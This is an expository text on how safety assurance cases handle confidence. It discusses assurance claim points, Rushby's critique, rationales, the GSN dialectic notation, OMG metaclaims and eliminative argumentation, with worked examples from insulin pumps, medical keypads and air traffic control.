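Rushby regards a confidence claim that fills the gap in an inference as a missing premise that belongs in the main argument. The first diagram in the 2011 paper on the two-layer design, for example, includes an explicit assumption that the developers have completely and correctly identified all hazards. According to SCSC's guidance on a similar diagram, this assumption "is no longer required" once a confidence argument covers the hazard list.

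Without the assumption, controlling hazards 1 and 2 doesn't show that the system is safe, because there might be a hazard 3. The safety argument has lost a premise it needs, and in its place the reader sees a small black rectangle that she is free to skip. The rules of the two-layer design don't require this, because "The system has no other credible hazards" is a claim about the system and so could be a goal in the safety argument.

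Other confidence claims explain why a step is reasonable, such as the claim that arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy in safety engineering. Rushby thinks such an explanation should be a written justification attached to the step. He considers it a mistake to treat a justification, which permits readers to move from the premises to the conclusion, as a claim, which is true or false. Plumer objected to Achilles's extra premise for a very similar reason.

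GSN's element for justifications is optional. Rushby prefers the practice in Claims-Argument-Evidence, another safety case notation, developed by the British company Adelard, which puts more emphasis on explaining each step. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* also calls for a stated justification with every strategy. Its first rule of thumb is to use arguments "for argumentation only", because authors clutter their cases when they turn work processes and project plans into claims. Confidence arguments consist largely of claims about work processes, so an author who followed this rule would have far fewer of them.

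Rushby suspects that the remaining confidence claims, which neither fill a gap nor explain a step, serve no purpose. He knows of no method for assessing how much they contribute to an inference, and so no way to tell when there are enough of them. Authors will then be tempted to add more "just in case", which Hawkins and colleagues complained about in single arguments. Moving these claims to a separate diagram makes the safety argument easier to read but doesn't help anyone judge how much they contribute.

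Measurement has progressed somewhat since 2015. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a way to calculate what probability to assign to an argument's conclusion, but they designed it for Assurance 2.0 rather than for ACPs. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, the meaning of GSN diagrams is still "largely informal". Without knowing exactly what a diagram means, it is hard to calculate how much an extra claim adds.

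### Why contexts and evidence are different

Rushby also rejects ACPs on context, for a reason unrelated to gaps. He follows Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper and later argued that a context element should only explain what a term means. A definition can't be right or wrong, so there is nothing to be confident about.

This works well for the pump's definition of "adequately safe". It works badly for the hazard list, which can be wrong by leaving out a hazard. Rushby answers that any context element that makes a claim about the world should be an assumption or an extra premise. The doubt about the hazard list therefore remains, but as doubt about an assumption or premise. Even a clear definition can lead an author to overlook something, such as the Bluetooth attacks on the pump.

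His view of context greatly affects the size of the case. Of the 50 elements at the top level of the pump's confidence argument, 44 come from the four items of context. If authors treated definitions as definitions and everything else as premises, most of those 44 would disappear, though some would come back as evidence for the new premises.

Rushby accepts confidence claims about evidence because he thinks evidence is weighed, whereas the premises of a reasoning step must all be true for the conclusion to follow. Each item of evidence supports a claim to some degree, and together the items support it more strongly. An assessor treats the claim as a "settled fact" once their total weight passes some threshold. A confidence claim can affect that weight. For example, test results count for more if the testers could reliably recognise a wrong answer.

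Rushby agrees with Hawkins and colleagues that these claims should stay out of the main structure of claims, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But he would keep none of the ten ACPs in their pump diagrams, because all of them are on inferences or contexts.

### A confidence claim that earns its place

*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) gives a numerical example of a useful confidence claim. To check whether a system is correct, testers compare its behaviour with a test oracle, which tells them what the right answer should be. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong.

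He models this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The inputs are:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- The system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- An assessor rates confidence that the specification is testable as high or low. A correct specification has a 95% chance of a high rating, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance.
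- With a correct specification, the oracle has a 99% chance of being correct if the rating is high and 70% if it is low. With an incorrect specification, these chances are 2% and 1%.
- A correct system always passes if the oracle is correct, and passes half the time if the oracle is bad. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one.

The confidence claim is that the testability rating is high. A high rating isn't evidence of correctness in the way a passed test is, and a system with a low rating can still be correct. Rushby compares the results of testing every system with those of testing only systems whose specification has a high rating.

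| | Testing alone | Only with a high testability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Chance that a system is correct if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Chance that a system is correct if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, which bears the names of John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, shows how well a piece of evidence E distinguishes a true claim C from a false one:

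[P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

The measure is 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and 1 when the evidence could never occur if the claim were false. For testing alone it is (0.9853 − 0.3307) / (0.9853 + 0.3307) = 0.497, which Rushby gives as 0.49. A correct system is then about three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, or about seven and a half times as likely with the high rating. Rushby mentions several rival measures and says there is no agreement on which is best.

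The rating helps because incorrect systems mostly go undetected when the oracle is bad. In the model, about 35% of incorrect systems have a bad oracle, and requiring a high rating reduces this to about 10%. One drawback, which the table doesn't show, is that the requirement excludes the roughly 6% of specifications that get a low rating, most of which are correct.

Rushby warns that he "plucked" these probabilities "from the air" and that nobody should consider them realistic. The published figures also contain an error somewhere, because the inputs don't produce the results. If an incorrect system passes 30% of the time with a bad oracle, its overall chance of passing is 13.7% without the rating and 7.6% with it, and adding the rating raises the measure from 0.76 to 0.86. Replacing the 30% with about 86% gives the published results.

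The rating improves the measure with both sets of numbers, by 0.27 with one but only 0.10 with the other. Changing one invented input therefore greatly changes how valuable the confidence claim seems. Rushby recommends using such models to explore "what if" questions, so that assessors can make better informal judgements about which evidence to ask for. In the longer report, Rushby adds that the testability check is only worth having if it significantly affects whether the oracle is correct. A reviewer could apply that test to many confidence claims without numbers, by asking which piece of evidence would be less reliable if the claim were false.

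### What a defender can answer

A defender of the two-layer design can do a similar calculation for an inference. Suppose every listed hazard is controlled, so the pump is certainly safe if the list is complete and has a 0.6 probability of being safe if it is incomplete. If a review by diabetes specialists raises the probability that the list is complete from 0.90 to 0.98, the probability that the pump is safe rises from 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.6) = 0.96 to 0.98 + (0.02 × 0.6) = 0.992. These inputs are invented, as are those in the testing example.

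Rushby opposes using probability to judge reasoning steps in this way. He thinks it ignores their logical content and turns a structured argument back into an unstructured collection of evidence. This is a fair criticism of methods that calculate one number for a whole case, but it is weaker against a calculation about a single step, which leaves the argument's structure intact. He would again prefer to make completeness a premise and use the specialists' review as evidence for it, though the reviewer would learn the same facts in both designs.

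Rushby's complaint that nobody can tell when there are enough confidence claims also applies, to a lesser degree, to evidence. He says that assessors need not put numbers on the weight of evidence, and that the final decision is a human judgement. Hawkins and colleagues also rely on expert judgement to decide whether a deficit is acceptable. Rushby has a better theory of what the experts should be judging, but someone still has to decide where to set his threshold.

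The defender's best answer is that few inferences in real safety cases are deductive. Hawkins and colleagues say that inductive arguments "typically dominate", and SCSC say they "typically pervade". Neither source gives a count, but there is good reason to expect most inferences to be inductive. Rushby discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature. The law holds only if nothing rigid encases the bar, nobody is hammering one end of it flat, and many other conditions are met, more than anyone could list. A claim that a pump is safe for thousands of patients depends on at least as many conditions.

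Rushby accepts that an author can never be certain of having listed every condition. He asks what anyone gains by calling the step inductive for that reason, since a reviewer can't learn from the label what is missing. An author who calls the step deductive claims that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter, which gives the reviewer a specific claim to challenge. Deductive steps also let reviewers check a large case one step at a time. If a step has an admitted gap, they must either ignore it or look elsewhere in the case for something that fills it.

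These advantages help a reviewer, but they add no knowledge about the missing conditions. When an author adds the premise "there are no other credible hazards", the inference becomes deductive and the doubt moves to the premise. Rushby himself cites a result in probability logic that the doubt about a conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises, so ten premises with a probability of 0.99 each guarantee only 0.90 for the conclusion. He considers the objection that premises strong enough to imply a safety claim may have poor evidence behind them, and replies that the developer should then change the system's design. That advice is sensible for a new pump but less helpful to someone assessing a railway that is already running.

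A reviewer might be unable to agree that a step's premises imply its conclusion, and also unable to name the premise that would fix it. Rushby has no rigorous way to measure the doubt in such a step. He suggests treating it like an evidential step, and admits this gives up much of the benefit of a structured argument. He also acknowledges that making every reasoning step in a large case deductive seems challenging, and that readers may find his recommendation impractical. In the shorter paper, he speculates that deduction will be easier for claims that software is correct than for claims that a whole system is safe, and says the question needs experiments.

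For steps that stay inductive, a reviewer needs to know why the author thinks they are good enough. A sentence or two will often do, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recognises that some justifications won't fit in a justification element, and lets authors refer to a separate argument instead. The completeness of a hazard list is a likely example, since it may depend on several methods of analysis, past accidents and the experience of the people involved. A justification that long, with its own evidence, is very hard to tell apart from a confidence argument.

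## Can doubts be answered beside each step without a second argument?

The justification for a single step can grow until it resembles a small confidence argument. Aleksander Jarzębowicz and Andrzej Wardziński of Gdańsk University of Technology based a design on this resemblance in *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* (2015). Their design keeps safety claims and confidence claims distinct but puts the doubts about each step next to that step.

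### From justification to rationale

A GSN justification usually defends a way of reasoning in general. For example, "Arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy" applies equally to a railway signal and an insulin pump. But Jarzębowicz and Wardziński think confidence depends on the particular case. A testing method may work well for one software module but be inadequate for another whose errors can depend on timing because it runs at the same time as other code.

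They therefore expand the justification into a *rationale*, the assertion that this strategy, with these premises, justifies this claim in this context. The rationale and the claims and evidence beneath it form a local confidence argument. Each step then has one branch for the safety premises and another for the rationale. NOR-STA, an assurance case program that their university developed, can show the safety part, the confidence part or both.

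Authors can still write a full, separate confidence argument and link its claims to the rationales. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński think this is useful, and suggest starting with a confidence argument about the company's safety management and development process. But they consider it equally important that readers can check each step's confidence argument beside the step itself.

One drawback of the design is that a rationale, unlike the position of an ACP, doesn't show whether the doubt concerns an inference, a context or a solution.

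### Three doubts about a software test

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński illustrate the method with the claim that a software function works correctly. The claim is supported by module tests, which check one part of the program at a time and cover the function's requirements. A reviewer might raise three doubts, each of which can be answered by one confidence claim under the rationale.

| Doubt | What it attacks | A claim that would answer it |
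|---|---|---|
| The test report may be wrong because the testing process is unreliable. | The evidence | The testing process is reliable. |
| The test method may not be enough to show that the function works. | The inference | The method can find the errors that matter in this function. |
| Other tests or operating staff may have reported errors that nobody fixed. | The claim itself | No reported error in the function remains unfixed. |

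Each confidence claim is there because somebody had a specific doubt, which gives authors a clearer limit than "anything that could have a bearing on safety". But the claim about unfixed errors differs from the other two, because a reported error that remains unfixed means the function doesn't work correctly, whatever the module tests found, while a function may still work even if the testing process is unreliable. Under Hawkins and colleagues' rule that goals must be about the system, the claim about unfixed errors could go in the safety argument.

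The theory behind the method has the same difficulty. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a rule of inference holds only if its *backing* is true and its *rebuttals* are false. They therefore want the confidence argument to address both. Rushby would treat such a condition as a missing premise rather than a confidence claim.

### The infusion pump review

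Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried the method on an existing assurance case for the Open PCA pump, a research design from Kansas State University. The safety part of the case has over 600 elements, including 96 claims, and covers human, software, hardware and mechanical failures.

They planned for one person to review the argument from the top down and for another to verify the results independently. They would decide whether each defeater was serious enough to need action. If it was, they could either change the main argument to remove the cause of the doubt or add a confidence argument. Because it is easy to keep raising less and less credible doubts about anything in a safety case, the reviewer recorded only doubts that he or she found credible.

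The reviewer began with a checklist of five types of defeater:

- arguments against the evidence
- arguments directly against the claim
- attacks on the validity of the inference rule
- attacks on the way a valid rule connects true premises to the conclusion
- attacks on whether the rule applies in this case

Unguided searching soon proved more efficient. The types were too general to direct attention to anything in a particular claim, and the reviewer had trouble telling them apart. For example, suppose the claim is that the pump always sounds an alarm when its tube is blocked, and a reviewer notices that the alarm might fail on battery power. This is counter-evidence to the claim, but it also shows that the inference rule left out battery operation.

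The review found 127 defeaters. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then built a new checklist of 13 faults from what the reviewer had found, and reported the percentage of defeaters under each. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Where the fault lies | Defeaters | Most common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inference rule | 63 | The rule doesn't specify every premise it needs (22) |
| Premises, including evidence | 56 | Unreliable or faulty premise (20); unclear or unverifiable premise (20) |
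| Context | 8 | Required context is missing (6) |

These groups resemble the three kinds of assertion that can have an ACP. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński had not planned this and were surprised by it. Rushby, who disputes the two-layer design, thinks a gap in an inference often calls for another premise in the main argument. The counts fit this view, since in 43 of the 127 cases the fault description lists a premise as missing or possibly missing.

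Only one defeater concerned a premise that belonged in the confidence argument instead of the safety argument, and only one other concerned a superfluous premise. Hawkins and colleagues had complained that authors fill safety arguments with this kind of material. The review gives their complaint little support, but it isn't a good test, because the pump's safety argument was written with little attention to confidence.

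Reviewers recorded few doubts about context, but in the full 2011 templates, context accounts for most of the confidence argument at the top of the insulin pump case. That case covers a different pump, and a reviewer may have recorded an incomplete hazard list as a missing premise rather than as a doubt about context. Even so, the difference suggests that templates can direct effort to places where reviewers have few doubts.

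Jarzębowicz and Wardziński addressed a subset of the defeaters that included every type. They resolved some by changing the main argument, for example by refining the context, others by adding confidence arguments, and the rest by doing both. They don't say how many they resolved each way. If each of the 127 doubts were answered with one claim and one item of evidence, the case would grow by 254 elements, or about 40%. That is much less than the full templates add, and resolving some doubts by changing the main argument would reduce it further.

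The case was an intentionally incomplete draft from the concept stage. Few of its inference rules were explained, which gave the reviewer more to doubt. This was the first such review, so Jarzębowicz and Wardziński could not say whether 127 was a high number. They don't report how often the second person agreed with the first, and they say the new checklist still needs validation on real assurance cases. The study shows that a reviewer can find many doubts by going through an argument step by step, but nobody reviewed the same case with ACPs for comparison.

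### Drawing the objection itself

A rationale holds the answers to doubts, but the diagram doesn't show the doubts as separate elements. Someone who reads "The testing process is reliable" has to work out what worried the reviewer. Defeaters do appear in confidence maps, an earlier kind of diagram from eliminative argumentation, and in the "dialectic" notation in version 3 of GSN.

The notation adds two symbols. A *challenge* is a dashed line with an open arrowhead that runs from a goal or solution to any element or link in the argument. A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated. According to SCSC, the symbols are meant to record counter-arguments and counter-evidence, and how the developer addressed them. SCSC connects this with Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases.

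All three doubts about the software function fit this notation:

- A goal stating "Operators reported an error that nobody fixed" challenges the goal that the function works correctly. If the report proves true, the author crosses out the goal.
- "Module tests cannot reveal timing errors" challenges the link between the test report and the goal. If this challenge succeeds, the author crosses out only the link. The report may be accurate and the function may work, but the report no longer supports the goal.
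- "The testers ran an old version of the software" challenges the solution that cites the test report.

Authors can also challenge an earlier challenge. If the developer finds that the operators' report concerned a different function, the author can add this finding as a goal that challenges the original objection, and cross the objection out. The objection and the reply both stay on the diagram, so a later reviewer can see that somebody considered the problem and can judge the reply. An unresolved challenge also stays visible, unlike a missing confidence claim.

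Version 3 also includes ACPs, so an author who doubts the test method can put an ACP on the link, challenge the link, or do both. SCSC acknowledges that guidance is still needed on how GSN's extensions interact. For some authors, the choice may depend on their software. The program gsn2x, which draws GSN diagrams, fully supports confidence arguments, but its developers do not plan to add the dialectic notation, according to gsn2x's *Standard support*.

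### Claims about claims

GSN defines what appears on a diagram, while a metamodel defines what a computer file may contain, so that different programs can exchange the same safety case. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes software standards, publishes such a metamodel, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026). Its formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and version 2.4 is in beta.

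In version 2.3, every claim is an assertion, and so is every link between claims, evidence and context. OMG allows any assertion to have "metaclaims", which are claims about it, and gives confidence in the assertion as an example subject. An author can therefore attach "The test method is adequate" to the link between a test report and a claim, the same place GSN would put an ACP.

A metaclaim is an ordinary claim, so it can have its own supporting argument and its own metaclaims. The definition doesn't limit the number of levels, so the file format doesn't prevent a regress. The metamodel also lets authors record challenges in the same file by flagging a link as a counter-argument or marking an assertion as defeated.

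OMG did not recommend any of these designs. Emmet (2011), in *No method of handling confidence in the ARM*, reported that the argument part of version 1.0 had no way to handle confidence. OMG closed the issue while preparing version 2.0, released in 2018. It had found no established method for representing confidence, not one accepted by "even a small group of industry", so it chose not to standardise one but mentioned metaclaims as a possibility.

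OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the issue list for version 2.4 of its *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, includes a complaint that the subject of a claim can be ambiguous, especially when a confidence claim is about part of the case itself. Draft changes to the metamodel give a claim an explicit "subject", which can be any element, instead of making it a metaclaim. OMG has also drafted a way for a claim to be about a whole model, which would suit the top claim of a separate confidence argument because that claim is about the whole safety argument.

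### Is the separation only a matter of display?

With claims stored in this way, the two-layer design and the rationale design can be two views of one file. A program can produce something close to a diagram with ACPs by hiding everything under the rationales and replacing each rationale with a black square. OMG already lets an argument have several interfaces that show different aspects of it to different audiences. Hawkins and colleagues wanted readers to have a short core argument, and a filter can provide one without a separate document.

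However, a filter can only hide claims that someone has labelled, and a wrong label can hide a premise that the safety argument needs. This happens if an author labels "The system has no other credible hazards" as a confidence claim, or does the same with the claim that no reported error remains unfixed.

A sensible rule would be to hide a claim only if it could be false without the system being faulty or having an uncontrolled hazard. A claim that the testing process was reliable can be hidden under this rule, since the function may work even if the testers were careless. The two kinds of claim differ in this way whether an author draws them on one page or two, so the separation is partly a property of the argument.

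Some doubts also affect many steps, and these need a separate argument even though doubts about a single step can be answered beside it. Suppose the same team tested 20 modules of a pump's software, and the rationale for each module relies on that team's work. A flaw in the team's methods would weaken all 20 steps. Filtering the 20 local arguments can't produce a judgement about this shared weakness, so somebody has to write one. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's links let a safety case author argue once, in a separate confidence argument, that the testing process is reliable, and link that argument to all 20 rationales.

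## How does eliminative argumentation build doubts into the argument?

Eliminative argumentation goes further than a rationale or a GSN challenge by making doubts the argument's main structure. An author supports a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method between 2012 and 2015 at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They began with a separate confidence argument, like that of Hawkins and colleagues, and ended with a single structure.

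### Removing doubts instead of counting successes

Eliminative argumentation rests on eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon's scientific method of 1620. Bacon distrusted conclusions reached by listing favourable instances. He thought a general rule deserves more belief when it has held in more kinds of circumstance, and that a single counterexample refutes it.

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. The biologist Karl von Frisch tested whether bees can tell colours apart by seeing if they would return to sugar on blue card. A hundred returns to the same card would not settle the question, because the bees might recognise the food by its smell or shape. Von Frisch had to vary the smell and the shape to rule out these explanations.

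In a safety case, this means that a successful test counts only if it removes a reason for doubt. In an example Graydon reproduces, the claim is that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, with 99% statistical certainty. The doubt is that the system will fail at least one of 4,603 random tests. A system that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 has a 0.999 chance of passing each test, so it would pass all 4,603 only about 1% of the time (0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01). Passing all the tests therefore eliminates the doubt.

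In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) accept that if 15,000 successful tests eliminate a doubt, 30,000 give no more confidence in the same claim. The extra tests could still support a claim of a lower failure rate, but that would be a new claim with its own doubts.

### From a confidence case to a confidence map

In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues kept the two-layer design. They agreed that it is best to separate claims about a system from claims about confidence, and they attached a "confidence case", drawn in GSN, to each ACP. Their confidence case has one main claim, that the author has eliminated all defeaters, instead of the three in Hawkins and colleagues' template. The claim has a branch for each kind of defeater.

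In one example, a program has four blocks of instructions, and the claim is that no block contains an error that shows up every time the block runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks.

- There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block, and the test eliminates three.
- There is one undercutting defeater, that the inference from successful runs to the absence of gross errors might be invalid. A deductive proof eliminates it.
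- There are three undermining defeaters: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may come from another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be incorrect. None has an answer yet.

The author has therefore eliminated four of eight doubts. The same test result appears in both the main case and the confidence case, so each node needs a prefix to show which case it belongs to.

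In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein introduced a different diagram, the confidence map, in *Eliminative Induction*. It accompanies an ordinary GSN argument, but it repeats the argument's claims and evidence and places the doubts among them. It also includes each inference rule, which GSN leaves implicit in an arrow. By 2015, the three researchers were calling their whole approach eliminative argumentation. They still called the diagram a confidence map, but it could serve as the argument itself because it held the claims, evidence, rules and doubts in one structure.

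### The five components and the two terminators

Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, extracted the rules of the notation in order to test whether a language model knew them. They list five components:

- A *claim* is a statement that is true or false.
- *Evidence* has the form "[something] showing P", such as "review results showing no ambiguities". The wording makes the author commit to an interpretation of the data.
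- An *inference rule* has the form "if P, then Q", where either P or Q, but not both, is an eliminated defeater. A rule therefore leads from the removal of a doubt to a claim, or from claims or evidence to the removal of a doubt.
- A *defeater* states a doubt. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "But".
- An *argument terminator* ends a branch.

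There are two terminators, and together they are the method's stopping rule.

An author may mark an inference rule "OK" only if the rule is a tautology, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false when its premise is true. Such a rule has no undercutting defeaters. The 2015 report's example is "If no errors exist, then the system is acceptably reliable", which is a tautology only if "errors" covers everything that could make the system fail. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, discusses a similar rule whose premise is that the code has no errors that static analysis, which checks code without running it, can detect. That rule cannot be marked "OK" because static analysis misses timing errors, specification mistakes and confusing user interfaces.

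An author may end a branch of the argument by marking a defeater "assumed OK" when it is so obviously false that more argument or evidence would be pointless. Graydon quotes the 2015 report, which describes this as the point where "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". This is a judgement, and Graydon notes that a reviewer may challenge it.

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues define "OK" for inference rules, but their table of rules also allows it on claims and evidence. The table allows "assumed OK" on claims and evidence as well as on defeaters.

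### A keypad, level by level

The 2013 paper applies the method to a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. The top claim, that the design mitigates entry errors, has three rebutting defeaters: a user may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, and one press may register twice. The inference rule is that the claim holds if the developers have dealt with every design error they identified, and its undercutting defeater is that they missed a relevant one.

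Goodenough and colleagues develop the doubt about markings further. In slightly simplified wording, that part of the map reads:

- Claim: Keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - Rebutting defeater: Unless analysis of the design reveals ambiguities.
    - Evidence: Results of a design review, which found no ambiguities.
      - Undermining defeater: But the reviewed design is not the current one. *Eliminated.*
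    - Inference rule: If a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous.
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless the review process was deficient. *Eliminated, because the review followed accepted practices.*
  - Rebutting defeater: Unless users made errors because the markings were ambiguous.
    - Evidence: Logs showing no user errors.
      - Undermining defeater: But the logs are inaccurate. *Eliminated.*
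    - Inference rule: If users made no errors, the markings are unambiguous.
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. *Eliminated.*
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless the users were atypical. *Open.*
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless the conditions of use were atypical. *Open.*

The review results eliminate the first rebutting defeater, and the logs eliminate the second, because no doubt remains about the results or the logs themselves. But the step from the logs to the claim is still weak, since experienced nurses in a quiet room might never make the mistakes a tired patient would make at night.

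The map gives a written reason for only one of the four eliminated doubts, the one about the review process. It marks the other three as eliminated without explaining why. One of these is the doubt about too few trials, which is hard to eliminate while the doubt about atypical conditions of use remains open. If the conditions were atypical, even a large number of trials might not have exposed every ambiguity.

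The map in this example puts safety and confidence claims in the same tree. "Keypad markings are unambiguous" is a claim about the device, and "the review followed accepted practices" is a claim about people that helps to support it. Hawkins and colleagues would put the two claims in different layers, joined by an ACP, which the map does not use.

Sorting the defeaters by kind would not fully recover the two layers. A program that hid every undercutting defeater would also hide the possibility that somebody missed a design error, which a reader interested only in safety would want to see.

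### True doubts and imperfect proofs

Some doubts turn out to be justified. Suppose tests show that a system occasionally fails at low temperatures. According to the 2012 report, the developer can either fix the system or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing. Goodenough later added that the developer could also show that the reported failure was not a failure, or accept it along with reduced confidence. If the developer accepts the failure, the argument's author can add a new defeater or reopen an eliminated one.

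Even a mathematical proof does not end a branch automatically. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, consider a physical triangle with a right angle between sides of 3 and 4. Pythagoras's theorem gives a third side of 5, and the claim is that the real side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The theorem is about an ideal triangle, so the step from the proof to the physical object has undercutting defeaters. For example, the object may not lie in a plane, or its measurements may differ too much from those in the model.

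In this case the researchers could calculate the effect of doubt about the measurements. They assumed that each of the two sides is accurate to 0.02 and the angle to one degree, all with 99% confidence. The third side is then within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66% confidence, so the claim falls short.

The calculation also helps the developer decide what to do next. An error of one degree in the angle changes the third side by about 0.04, while an error of 0.02 in either of the other sides changes it by less than 0.02, so the angle is the first thing to measure again. Goodenough and Weinstock say they were fortunate to have such a calculation. There is no comparable formula for a doubt like "the users were atypical".

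### Why "2 of 3" does not mean two thirds

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein summarise a map with a count, written *i*|*n* and read "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of doubts the map's author has identified and *i* is the number eliminated. Only the defeaters at or nearest the ends of branches count, because they replace the more general doubts above them. The keypad list has eight defeaters. The two rebutting ones don't count, and four of the other six are eliminated, so the count is 4|6.

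They call this count a Baconian probability, but it does not measure how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose an author has eliminated two of three doubts, and the claim is false only if the third doubt is true. The count is 2|3 whether that doubt has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, which makes the claim 99.9% likely, or an even chance, which makes the claim 50% likely.

For the same reason, nobody should reduce the count like a fraction. A count of 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one. A count of 0|*n* does not mean that the claim is false, and *n*|*n* means only that the author has answered every doubt on the list. (Whether the list is complete is a separate problem.)

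Goodenough and colleagues compare the two kinds of measure using the four-block program. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a gross error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴ = 0.996 before testing. Testing three blocks raises that probability to 0.999 and moves the count of rebutting defeaters from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the count more insightful, and it does better describe what the test achieved. But someone deciding whether to release the program would also want to know that a gross error was unlikely from the start.

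The count depends on how the author divides the doubts. The program has only two paths, so an author who lists doubts by path gets 1|2 from the same test instead of 3|4. One doubt remains in both versions, and the 2015 report advises readers to focus on the number remaining.

That number can be misleading too. If the keypad argument had left out the user trials, the count would be 2|2, which counts as total confidence in this method. Adding the trials lowers confidence to 4|6, with two doubts left open. Yet most people would be more confident in the markings after trials in which nobody made an error, even if the trials were imperfect. In 2013, the researchers were still investigating how their approach explains the value of independent lines of evidence.

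Graydon objects that eliminative argumentation counts eliminated doubts, whereas Cohen's original measure was a rank. Cohen ordered tests by importance, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed test 3 had therefore also passed tests 1 and 2, and had more support than a similar hypothesis that failed at test 3. Eliminative argumentation dropped this ordering. Graydon imagines two doubts about a test report: the testers used the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Eliminating only the doubt about the memory error gives 1|2, the same result as eliminating only the much more serious doubt about the version.

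Goodenough and his co-authors had noticed this problem and replied that developers would leave trivial doubts off the list. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, and that no study has validated the count. He also describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues (2016) to convert the counts into a probability distribution. Under that proposal, eliminating eight of ten doubts gives more confidence than eliminating four of five, although it leaves two doubts open instead of one. Graydon's criticism is a good reason not to compare safety cases by their counts, but a reviewer can still use the list of open doubts.

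### How users have changed the method

*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the method by the Canadian company Critical Systems Labs and two of the method's inventors. This version relaxes several of the original rules. Argument writers "resolve" doubts rather than eliminate them, because complete elimination is often impossible. Claims may rest on sub-claims, which the original method did not allow. Writers may also mark evidence "OK" if they accept it without further doubt, whereas the original method reserved that mark for tautologies.

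A new mark, "residual", works as a third terminator. An author uses it to accept a doubt without further argument, admitting that the doubt may be true and reporting it as part of the risk, whereas she uses "assumed OK" to say that a doubt is false.

The largest change is to inference rules, which now include the level of confidence that a particular set of evidence gives: unknown, low, moderate or high. For example, a developer may doubt that a sorting routine is free of defects. Under one rule, code inspection and unit tests together resolve this doubt with moderate confidence. Under another, adding a formal proof raises the confidence to high. The diagram marks the proof as unavailable because it does not exist yet. The argument therefore also serves as a plan for collecting evidence, which is why the approach is called incremental.

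Their longer example draws on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic system. Controllers assign each aircraft an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software could show one's altitude as the other's, and they might fly too close together. The top claim is that codes are unique over a tolerable number of seconds.

One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive with a code already in use. The reply is that the system will detect the duplicate and that the duplication will be resolved in time. The claim about detection rests on software tests, simulations and historical field data. But the simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions. The simulation scripts come from real operations, which alone gives low confidence at best. An analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise confidence to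 high, but no such analysis is available.

The low confidence passes up through the rules, so the author cannot claim high confidence that the doubt about arriving aircraft is resolved. A reader can see that a specific missing analysis is partly responsible, but supplying it would not be enough, because the argument that duplicates are resolved in time is also unfinished. The confidence levels come from engineering judgement, and Diemert and colleagues say that a formal way to combine them is still a research topic. The example illustrates the notation and does not compare it with another design.

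*Certus* (2025) describes a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, in which ordinary premises raise confidence in a claim and defeaters lower it. Favourable evidence therefore counts directly, whereas in eliminative argumentation it counts only by removing doubts. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) calls eliminative argumentation "a contrary approach to assurance", although the tools for Assurance 2.0 support it.

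Engineers have used the method on real systems. Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe a 509-node eliminative argument for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They call the argument medium-sized and present their paper as an experience report rather than a comparison of methods.

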